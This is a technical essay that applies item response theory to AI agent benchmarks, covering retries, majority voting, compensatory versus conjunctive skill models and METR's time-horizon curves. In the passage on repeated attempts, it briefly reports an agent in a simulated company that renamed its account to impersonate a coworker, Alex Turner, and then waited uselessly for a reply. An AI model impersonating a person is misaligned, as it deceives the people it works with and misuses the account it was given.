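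| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Steeper component curves have the same effect as wider gaps. The model uses only the discrimination multiplied by the distance between ability and difficulty, so doubling every discrimination is equivalent to doubling every such distance.

In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Item Response Functions* (1984), Frederic Lord considered an item that a person can answer only by knowing the answers to two other items, and looked for models in which all three items have the same form of response curve. Rasch curves do not meet this requirement if the two items are independent given ability, because the product of two Rasch curves is not a Rasch curve. With twenty such components of equal difficulty, an agent needs an ability 3.3 units above their common difficulty to have a 50% chance of completing the whole task. Under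 the minimum rule, if all components depend on the same ability and have equally steep curves, the curve for the task is the curve of its hardest component.

When agents have separate abilities, the weakest component is the one with the smallest θ_k − b_k, which can differ between agents. In the earlier example, the agent with abilities 2 and −1 usually fails on the second skill, while an agent with those abilities reversed usually fails on the first. A single weakest-link difficulty per task makes sense only if agents mostly struggle with the same components.

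### What a second try can fix

So far each component has had one chance to succeed, but agents can often try again. If an agent notices every failure and each new attempt is independent of the last, two tries turn a chance of p into 1 − (1 − p)². The effect depends heavily on where the risk lies:

| Components | One try each | Up to two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
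| One at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nineteen at 0.95 and one at 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| One that the agent cannot do at all | 0 | 0 |

A second try almost eliminates accumulated slips, but the hard component remains an obstacle. This brings the product closer to the minimum. In the second row, the weakest component now has a 0.51 chance of success and the whole task has a 0.50 chance. So an agent that retries well may behave as the weakest-link idea predicts, even on tasks with many components.

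An agent with a 0.05 chance of passing a component on each try would eventually pass it, although it takes 14 tries to reach an even chance. More tries don't help an agent that lacks the skill altogether. If the agent can retry once, repeating only the failed components gives it a 0.95 chance of completing the twenty-component task, compared with 0.59 for starting the whole task again.

Both assumptions behind these figures are hard to meet. Let D be the chance that the agent detects a failure, and R the chance that its next attempt succeeds after it detects one. A second try then raises a component's chance of success from p to p + (1 − p)DR. With D = 0.5 and R = 0.95, the twenty-component task has a 0.59 chance of success. If R is also only 0.5, because whatever caused the first failure tends to cause the second, that chance is 0.47.

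### Repeated attempts in practice

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far repetition can go under good conditions. It applies a system called MAKER to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made no errors, whereas an agent that got one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand.

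It asked a language model for each move separately and repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes gives the right answer with a chance of

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With k = 3, voting raises accuracy on an easy step from 0.95 to 0.9999 but lowers it on a hard step from 0.40 to 0.23, because it picks the most common answer without checking whether it is correct. Independent retries with a reliable check always help a little, even on a hard step. Voting can still work when accuracy is below 0.5 if the wrong answers vary enough that the right one is the most common.

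MAKER's task had hardly any steps so hard that voting would make errors more likely. The prompt gave the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out, although the models usually proposed the same strategy when asked for one. The errors were also close to independent. Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 moves and ran them twice, and no move came out wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves had repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these repeated errors.

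Agents without such a procedure often miss or repeat their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

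These percentages don't estimate D and R, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that corrects its one mistake usually succeeds, so its run is excluded. Wang and colleagues did find several errors that agents repaired before failing for another reason. Their results are better evidence about why a second attempt may fail like the first. A language model judged from the records that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments.

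Extra time doesn't help an agent that doesn't know it has failed. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

A long run also doesn't imply that a task has many components. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* that an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing one subtask is repeatedly failing a short task. They therefore measure a task by the fewest effective actions that would complete it, which is eight for finding and buying a pair of headphones online. In one of their examples, a click on a web page fails and the agent repeats it over several steps, which is a retry with R close to zero.

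### When there is another way

A different method can rescue an agent where repetition can't. If any one of M routes is enough to get past a component, and the routes fail independently, the chance of getting past it is

1 − (1 − r₁) × … × (1 − r_M),

where r_m is the chance that route m works. Suppose the component at 0.30 in the first task has a second route that works half the time. Its chance rises to 1 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65, and the chance of solving the task rises from 0.26 to 0.56. Even an agent with no chance at all on the first route would now get past the component half the time.

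Alternative routes reverse the rule about which skill to improve. The logarithm of the chance of failure is a sum, and its slope with respect to the ability for route m is −r_m, so extra ability helps most on the strongest route. One more unit of ability on the 0.50 route raises the component's chance of success to 0.81, while one more unit on the 0.30 route raises it to 0.77.

The DINO model is the psychometric counterpart for skills that are either present or absent, and it requires only one of the listed skills. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* extends that rule to items with successive stages. The respondent must pass every stage but needs only one of the skills listed for each. This seems a natural description of many agent tasks, in which the agent must complete every stage but can choose how. The method also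 allows a weighted mixture of this rule and the one that requires every listed skill.

Web agents provide real examples. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks that involve several live websites, such as comparing products or planning a trip. In 23 runs, when a product page failed to display properly, an agent running GPT-5.4 searched the page's underlying code for the stock and size information. When a site was blocked, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes found an archived copy. An analyst would have been wrong to list "open the product page" as a required component of these tasks.

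Changing approach can also make things worse. In a task about clinical trials, the Opus agent had already opened seven or eight of the relevant pages when it switched to collecting the information with a script. It never filled in the required document and failed all seven of the task's requirements.

### What agents gain from more steps

Odysseys counts a task as solved only if the agent meets every requirement on the task's list, which has about six entries on average. With a limit of 100 steps, where each step is one call to the language model, the Opus agent met an average of 69% of a task's requirements and solved 44.5% of the tasks. If every task had six requirements and the agent had an independent 69% chance of meeting each one, it would solve only about 11% of the tasks. The higher actual rate doesn't show that requirements within a task depend on one another, because the tasks vary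 so much in difficulty. The agent solved 97.8% of the easy ones and 11.0% of the hard ones.

Doubling the limit to 200 steps raised the share of solved tasks to 76.5%:

| Steps allowed | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by the Opus agent | 44.5% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.5% |

This gain isn't necessarily due to retries, because these were longer single runs, and an agent can use extra steps for work it hasn't started yet. The Opus agent reached the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks. Its most common failure was to keep gathering information and run out of steps before writing the document the task asked for, so it never attempted the writing. Some of the extra steps surely went into second attempts and alternative routes, but Jang and colleagues don't report how many.

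The results show that the 100-step limit concealed much of what the agent could do, but also that the limit was not the only obstacle. At 200 steps, 14.5% of runs still reached the limit. Even if all of those had eventually succeeded, the agent would have solved only 86% of the tasks, and there is little reason to expect some of them to succeed with more steps. On a task about planning a birthday weekend in New York, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices and never opened the pages for individual baseball games or wrote the summary. Moving from research to writing may be a hard component for this agent, and more steps help only if it eventually makes that move.

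A smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, had solved only one of 76 hard tasks after 100 steps and no more after 200, while the Opus agent rose from about 10% to 64.5% on the same tasks. The smaller agent may lack the necessary skill, in which case retries would not help. Jang and colleagues also interpret the result as a limit of capability, and describe the agent switching between browser tabs without meeting the requirements. However, its flat score is weak evidence about what more attempts would have achieved, because only 10.5% of its runs reached the 200-step limit and the larger budget therefore gave it few additional attempts.

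## Can right-or-wrong results show whether skills compensate for one another?

An agent's log may record which step failed, but most test data contain only a 1 or a 0 for each item. Psychometricians have spent decades trying to tell from such scores whether abilities add up or multiply. Additive and multiplicative models are hard to tell apart even in simulations, where the researcher knows which model generated the answers, mainly because few respondents are strong in one ability and weak in the other.

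### Twenty matched items

Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, invented a test of 20 items that draw on two abilities. They chose compensatory parameters that gave realistic proportions of correct answers. For each item, they searched for the conjunctive parameters that brought 2,000 simulated respondents' chances of success closest to their chances under the compensatory model. The matched versions were about equally hard on average, so any difference had to come from how the abilities combine. They repeated the matching for correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 between the abilities.

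Their item 11 gives both abilities the same weight. With uncorrelated abilities, its compensatory version is σ(0.91θ₁ + 0.91θ₂ − 0.21) and its conjunctive version is σ(1.24(θ₁ + 0.78)) × σ(1.25(θ₂ + 0.75)). About 46% of respondents solve either version. Each cell below gives the compensatory chance first and the conjunctive chance second:

| | θ₂ = −2 | θ₂ = 0 | θ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 2 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
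| θ₁ = 0 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.70 |
| θ₁ = −2 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.17 |

The two versions differ by at most 0.07 in the three cells where the abilities are equal, and by 0.28 in the two corners where one ability is high and the other low.

These differences almost disappear in the total scores. For each score from 0 to 20, the share of respondents who got it differed by at most 0.015 between the models. The compensatory test produced slightly more scores near the maximum.

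Spray and colleagues also calculated how often a fully informed judge, who knows two respondents' true abilities and their answers to the same item, could tell which answer came from which model. Guessing is right 50% of the time. When the abilities were uncorrelated, the judge was right 55.5% of the time on the most revealing item, which drew on both abilities, and 51.2% of the time on an item that depended almost entirely on one.

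Correlation makes the task harder still. The second column of this table follows from the normal distribution that the simulation used, and the other two give Spray and colleagues' results:

| Correlation between abilities | Respondents whose abilities differ by 2 or more | Total scores needed from each model | Judge's accuracy on the most revealing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 1,678 | 55.5% |
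| 0.25 | 10.2% | 3,242 | 54.5% |
| 0.50 | 4.6% | 7,466 | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 15,311 | 51.9% |

The third column is the number of scores that would give a 95% chance of detecting the difference at a significance level of 1%.

The models do not become more alike as the correlation between abilities rises. When Spray and colleagues matched item 11 for a correlation of 0.75, the conjunctive model's chance of a correct answer for a respondent with abilities of 2 and −2 fell to 0.10, while the compensatory model's stayed at 0.45. The gap for such respondents grew, but there were almost none of them, so the results could barely show it. Matching the two versions mainly meant making them agree for respondents whose two abilities were similar, which is easy.

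Spray and colleagues then fitted a general formula that contains both models:

1/P = 1 + e^(−(z₁ + z₂)) + μ(e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂)).

Here z₁ and z₂ are the distances between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the discriminations. A μ of 0 gives the compensatory model and a μ of 1 gives the product. With 2,000 simulated respondents, the average estimate of μ was between 0.01 and 0.11 for compensatory data and between 0.71 and 0.80 for conjunctive data. The individual answers were therefore enough to separate the models when the respondents' abilities were treated as known, but on a real test the analyst has to estimate those abilities from the same answers.

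Spray and colleagues concluded that the differences were real but "probably not significant from any practical standpoint." That is reasonable for a test meant to produce total scores, but less so for deciding what to train. For a respondent with abilities of 2 and −2, another unit of the strong ability raises the chance of solving item 11 from 0.45 to 0.67 under the compensatory version, but leaves it at 0.17 under the conjunctive version.

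### Estimating the conjunctive model

Comparing the two models on real answers requires estimating both, and for a long time nobody could reliably estimate the conjunctive one. In 1996, Ackerman wrote in *Graphical Representation of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Analyses* that no software for it existed. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) made reliable estimation possible. It takes a long random walk through the possible parameter values and spends the most time among those that the data make most probable.

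Bolt and Lall (2003), in *Estimation of Compensatory and Noncompensatory Multidimensional Item Response Models*, tested MCMC estimation on simulated answers that depended on two abilities. Simpson (2005), in *Use of a Variable Compensation Item Response Model to Assess the Effect*, summarizes their results. Estimates for the noncompensatory model, a product of Rasch factors, were adequate when the abilities correlated at 0 or 0.3, but at 0.6 adequate estimates required more items and respondents. The compensatory model's parameters were easier to recover in every condition.

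Simpson's own simulations show one way the estimation fails. They used MCMC to fit Spray and colleagues' general formula, with all discriminations fixed at 1, to simulated responses from either 3,000 or 6,000 respondents on 25 items. In the larger samples, the random walk sometimes swapped an item's two difficulties, so that values for one component were reported as estimates for the other. Across all conditions, the estimates of the first difficulty correlated only 0.47 to 0.69 with the true values, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 for the estimates of μ.

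Forcing the two difficulties of each item to be equal solved much of the problem. The typical error in the difficulties fell from between 0.56 and 0.76 to between 0.16 and 0.25, measured against the average of the two true difficulties. But under this restriction the model can't show which component of an item is harder, and that information is essential to a weakest-link analysis.

Fitting a noncompensatory model to real data can fail. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports an attempt to fit one to a physics test, but the estimates never settled on stable values.

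Researchers no longer lack software for fitting these models. The R function smirt, documented in *Multidimensional Noncompensatory, Compensatory and Partially Compensatory Item Response Model*, fits all three kinds to the same table of right and wrong answers.

### Does the better-fitting model have the right form?

DeMars (2016), in *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models*, tested whether fit measures could be used to identify the model that generated the answers. DeMars simulated answers from two partially compensatory models. One was the product model, and the other added an interaction term to the compensatory sum, so that the benefit of one ability depends on the level of the other. DeMars then fitted both models and the ordinary compensatory model to the answers.

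Information criteria such as AIC and BIC generally favored either the model that had generated the data or the compensatory model. None of the data were fully compensatory, so the criteria were wrong whenever they favored the compensatory model. Favoring it on real answers is therefore weak evidence that one ability can make up for another.

DeMars found that the model that had generated the data estimated the chances of success most accurately. When that was the product model, however, its estimates of the item parameters were sometimes far off. All the models estimated the respondents' abilities about equally well.

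Compensatory models have usually done better than noncompensatory ones on real tests. Simpson's review found no study in which a noncompensatory model did better on a task of interest to educational testing. In 1991, Van Leeuwe and Roskam found that a compensatory model fitted answers better than a noncompensatory one on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bolt and Lall got the same result for a test of English usage.

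The English result is hard to interpret because the two models differed in more than their form. Only the compensatory model had discrimination parameters, since the conjunctive model was a product of Rasch factors. Simpson notes that Bolt and Lall conceded this difference might explain why the compensatory model fit better. Janssen and De Boeck's synonym data suggest that it could, because letting the weights vary mattered more in those data than the choice between adding and multiplying.

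Giving both models the same number of parameters would help, but might not make the comparison fair. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the Complexity of Item Response Theory Models*, point out that a model's flexibility also depends on the form of its equation. They studied this by fitting several models, most with equal numbers of parameters, to 1,000 randomly generated data sets. An equation that can fit many arbitrary patterns also has an advantage on real data, and AIC and BIC do not correct for this advantage because they penalize only the number of parameters.

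Simpson also looked for differences between items within one test, using British ten-year-olds' answers to 28 matrix puzzles. The results gave some support to the hypothesis that puzzles with a higher working-memory load would allow less compensation. But a separate statistical check suggested that the puzzles measured only one dimension, and such data provide little evidence about how two abilities combine.

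### What does the wrong model cost?

If the two models fit almost equally well, an analyst might simply use the easier one. The harm depends on which respondents matter. In *The impact of ignoring the partially compensatory relation between ability dimensions*, Buchholz and Hartig (2018) fitted a compensatory model to partially compensatory data in two simulation studies. The effect on test scores was negligible when abilities were normally distributed. When abilities were uniformly distributed, which puts more people at the extremes, the model greatly underestimated a respondent's high ability if their other ability was low.

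Tamano and colleagues measured this error and explained it. They simulated a million learners with two uncorrelated, normally distributed skills. Of the 120 problems, 100 required both skills and 20 required only one, with 10 for each skill. They generated the answers with the conjunctive model, fitted the compensatory model to them, and compared the estimated skills with the true ones.

The largest errors were in the same corners as in the table for item 11. Among learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the model underestimated the strong skill by about 0.4 standard deviations on average but estimated the weak skill almost correctly. It slightly overestimated learners near the average on both skills, by roughly 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations.

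Suppose that equations are the hard part of a problem and fractions the easy part. Most learners who fail do so because of the equations, so the fitted compensatory model gives the equation skill most of the weight. It therefore predicts that a learner who is very good at equations but bad at fractions will usually succeed. When this learner usually fails, the model can fit the failures only by lowering its estimates of the learner's skills, and it lowers the equation estimate most because that skill has the most weight. After many such problems, the model rates the learner as mediocre at equations.

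For learners near the average, the error has the opposite sign because the chance of success is slightly higher under the conjunctive model than under the compensatory one (0.52 against 0.45 in the middle cell of the table). These learners solve a few more problems than the fitted model predicts, so their estimates rise.

The reported uncertainty does not reveal these problems. Tamano and colleagues found that the usual variances of the item parameters differed by less than 2% on average from variances that allow for the model being wrong. Their analysis suggests that the opposite mistake, fitting a conjunctive model to compensatory data, would overestimate an uneven learner's weak skill, but they did not test this.

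The studies disagree about how serious the problem is. With normally distributed abilities, Buchholz and Hartig found negligible effects, whereas Tamano and colleagues found errors of 0.4. The test may partly explain the difference, since five-sixths of Tamano and colleagues' problems required both skills, leaving few others to correct the estimates. The affected group is limited to the two extreme corners, which contain one learner in eight when the skills are uncorrelated and fewer when they are correlated. The average error over all learners can therefore be small even when the error for some of them is large.

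The compensatory model is probably good enough for ranking respondents by overall performance. Even poorly estimated parameters can preserve their ranking. In Simpson's simulations, the expected number of correct answers was typically off by about 4 points out of 25 but correlated above 0.90 with the true value. Simpson concluded that these estimates might still be useful when only rank order matters.

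Rankings on a single skill are less reliable. In Tamano and colleagues' simulation, a learner with a true score of 1.2 on one skill and a very low score on the other would get an estimate of about 0.8 on the first skill. A learner with a true score of 0.9 on both would get about 0.85 on that skill and rank above the first learner, who is actually better at it. Tamano and colleagues give entrance examinations as a case where such an error matters even if it affects only one student.

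### Which answers carry the information?

Choosing respondents by their abilities can make a test much more informative. Suppose an analyst knows both versions of item 11 and wants a 95% chance of telling them apart at the 1% significance level. About 40 respondents with abilities of 2 and −2 would be enough, but the analyst would need more than 700 respondents who are at 0 on both abilities.

To support a conjunctive model, the data must include both respondents who are strong in one skill but weak in the other and respondents who are equally good at both. If the uneven respondents fail more often than a compensatory model predicts, the analyst can raise the item's difficulty until the prediction fits. But the model will then predict too few correct answers from respondents who are equally good at both skills, and this contrast is the evidence for a conjunctive model. The data should also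 include respondents with the opposite strength and weakness, because otherwise giving more weight to the first group's weak skill would explain the failures.

The analyst also has to know which respondents are good at one skill but not the other. Items that require only fractions show how good each respondent is at fractions, regardless of how fractions and equations are assumed to combine. The two models have the same formula when only one ability is involved, so these items cannot distinguish them on their own. The analyst can then check whether respondents who are good at only one of the two skills solve the problems that require both.

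Fu, Strachan and colleagues (2020), in *The Recovery of Correlation Between Latent Abilities*, found a related benefit of single-ability items in simulations with two and three abilities. Under both compensatory and noncompensatory models, estimates of the correlation between abilities were best when every item measured just one ability. Larger samples and longer tests also helped. But a test made up entirely of single-ability items would contain no evidence about compensation, so a test for that purpose needs both single-ability items and items that measure more than one ability.

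Even with a good mixture of items, the analyst has to decide what the abilities are. Ackerman argues that the statistical results make sense only alongside the items' content. If an item that supposedly isolates fractions also requires careful reading, poor readers will look weak at fractions, and their failures on combined problems will be little evidence about whether skill at equations can compensate for weakness at fractions.

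## How well does task length predict whether an AI agent succeeds?

A length-based model predicts success only from how long a task takes a person, which an analyst can measure before any agent attempts it. Across software tasks that take people from a second to many hours, this time is a good predictor of which ones agents solve. It is much less useful for telling which of two similarly long tasks an agent is more likely to solve, and in some other kinds of work it hardly predicts success at all.

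### Three length-based curves

METR models the chance that an agent solves a task with human time t as

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here h is the agent's time horizon, the task length t at which its chance of success P is 0.5, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 on its software tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by e^0.6, or about 1.8. METR's model is close to the Rasch model, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty, except that METR lets β differ between agents.

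Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that every minute of human time carries the same risk of failure:

P = 2^(−t/h).

In Ord's model, an agent that succeeds on h-minute tasks half the time succeeds on tasks twice as long a quarter of the time, so its time horizon, h, is a half-life. The model is conjunctive because the agent has to get through every minute of the task without failing. But every minute is equally risky, so the task has no weakest link.

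The Weibull curve adds a parameter k to let the risk change:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. When its shape parameter k is 1, it is the same as Ord's curve. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. With k = 0.6, the risk per minute at the 100-minute mark is 40% of the risk at the 10-minute mark.

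The table gives the three predictions for an agent with a time horizon of two hours:

| Human time | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 15 minutes | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 1 hour | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 hours | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 8 hours | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 16 hours | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

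An eight-hour task, for example, is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the logistic model predicts a success probability of σ(−0.6 × 2) = σ(−1.2) = 0.23. The same task lasts four half-lives, so the constant-risk model predicts 2^(−4) = 0.06. The Weibull curve gives 2^(−4^0.6) = 2^(−2.30) = 0.20.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord first compared the half-life curve with METR's logistic curve by drawing both over the results of six agents. The half-life curve looked better for some agents and worse for others, and Ord preferred it because it has one parameter per agent instead of two. It did not suit people so well. The human professionals in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A half-life of 1.5 hours predicts only 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success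 rate once per doubling of length instead of once per half-life. The corrected figure makes the departure from constant risk much larger.)

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits the change to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. In these curves, a shape parameter k below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's values of k clustered around 0.6 for agents, and the value for people was about 0.37. An extra parameter almost guarantees a better fit, but Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every agent. Newer agents had a lower risk of failure throughout a task, but k had changed little over the years.

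Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves and found that the logistic fit only slightly better. The data can hardly separate them because, as the table shows, their predictions are never more than 0.04 apart for tasks of 15 minutes to 8 hours. They differ much more at high reliability. With the table's parameters, the human time at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time is 36 seconds on the logistic curve and 6 seconds on the Weibull curve. For the actual fits, Ord puts the Weibull figure at a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly favors the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data but considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

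A falling risk could mean that an agent becomes safer once it has survived the early part of a task, perhaps because it has understood what to do. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions another explanation in a footnote, that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. The fits do not establish the first explanation, because they use only the length of each task and whether each run succeeded, not when a run failed. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It solves 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant risk that matched the 45% would predict only 20% at four hours. The risk seems to fall with length even though it is constant within every task, because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the safer half.

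So a k of 0.6 may describe how agents behave during a task, or how much tasks of the same length differ, or both.

### Which curve predicts new tasks best?

In March 2026 METR compared more than ten ways of predicting an agent's success rate from the time a task takes humans. They included the logistic and Weibull curves, curves that leave more room for surprising failures, and several methods that assume no particular formula. METR tested each one by leaving out an agent's runs on a whole family of similar tasks, fitting it to that agent's other results, and predicting the missing ones, and repeated this for every agent and family. Leaving out whole families matters because an agent's result on one task can reveal its result on a near copy.

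A logistic model with one slope shared by all agents made the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error. The Weibull curve, the ordinary logistic curve and one of the formula-free methods did almost as well.

The shared slope makes the length-based model simpler and closer to a true Rasch model. Each agent has one number, its horizon, and the agents' curves never cross, so an agent that is better on short tasks is also better on long ones. METR interprets the result to mean that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds noise that outweighs the benefit. The result does not prove that all agents have the same slope. It is still the strongest evidence for length-based models, because one number per agent and one per task predicted unfamiliar tasks at least as well as anything more elaborate that METR tried.

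Predictions for individual agents are less certain, especially near the top of the range. When METR made this comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. The reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in its 50% horizon and 2 in its 80% horizon. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, and the shared-slope model gave a little over 8 hours.

When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The logistic curve gives failure on a very short task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. An unexpected failure on an easy task can therefore raise the estimate of what an agent can do on hard ones.

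The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Its developer, Anthropic, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can influence the result. The research-engineering tasks were long for people but not correspondingly hard for Opus 4.6, and a length-based model cannot represent such exceptions.

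### The longest tasks

Task length is hardest to evaluate as a predictor on the long tasks needed to test the newest agents, because few of those tasks have measured human times. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The human times came from successful timed attempts for only 5 of those 31 tasks and were estimated for the rest. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the changed tasks and random variation between runs.

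Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time. When an agent solves nearly every task in the suite, there are few failures from which to estimate that length. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

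METR published newer results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that agents such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that the best agents can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

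Estimates of how long a task takes humans remain uncertain even for longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes that uncertainty in METR's calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Errors in task times weaken the predictions when they differ from task to task. METR's March analysis estimated that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true human time, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. An error that affects every task equally does no harm. If everyone METR timed had worked at half the proper speed, every t and every h would double, but the ratio t/h, which determines P, would stay the same.

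### How much difficulty does length leave out?

The curves so far treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard. To see what this misses, an analyst can estimate each task's difficulty from the agents' results and then compare it with human time. Nguyen and Fithian did this in October 2026 with 26 agents and METR's 228 tasks. They wrote a task's difficulty as

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

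The function f converts the time a task takes humans into the average difficulty of tasks of that length. It is a flexible curve that never falls as time increases. Similar tasks share the family effect, and the task effect is whatever difficulty remains. The chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, with the same slope for all agents.

If METR's length-based model were exactly right, f would be a straight line and the other two effects would be zero. Nguyen and Fithian found that f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 20-minute task was barely harder for agents than a 3-minute task. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

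The flexible curve also predicted better than the shared-slope logistic model. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and their model had a lower estimated error on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. The curves were nearly the same for the strongest agents, so the bend matters little for predicting the success of current agents on METR's tasks, although it matters a great deal for interpreting past progress.

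Human time explains difficulty least well in the flat stretch, for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. These tasks still differ in difficulty, but knowing their length barely helps predict which are hard. Some other property must account for the differences, and Nguyen and Fithian's model does not show what it is.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item response model in which difficulty rises linearly with log human time, but each task can be harder or easier than its length predicts. A task's residual is the difference between its difficulty and the predicted difficulty, which Moss expressed in units of time. A ten-minute task with a large positive residual might be as hard for agents as a typical 50-minute task.

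The residuals were large, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 4.7 in human time. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task of nearly five hours, and one that is one standard deviation easier is as hard as a typical 13-minute task.

These differences matter most when an agent has to be reliable. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length. For random tasks of a given length, the 80% horizon falls to less than a minute, because some of them are unusually hard. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes. In the discussion of Moss's post, a statistician who works with METR disputed the size of the gap. The statistician agreed that the calculation should cover random tasks, but had obtained 80% horizons for recent agents about twice as long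 as METR's. The statistician's best guess was that Moss's residuals include the errors in experts' estimates of human time.

Those errors probably do not account for most of the residuals. If 29% of the tasks have estimated times and each of the others has two successful timings, errors in human time of the size METR reported in March would produce only about a fifth of the variance that Moss found. The calculation is rough because the number of timings varies between tasks, but it suggests that agents really do find some one-hour tasks much harder than others.

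### Can a high correlation hide large errors?

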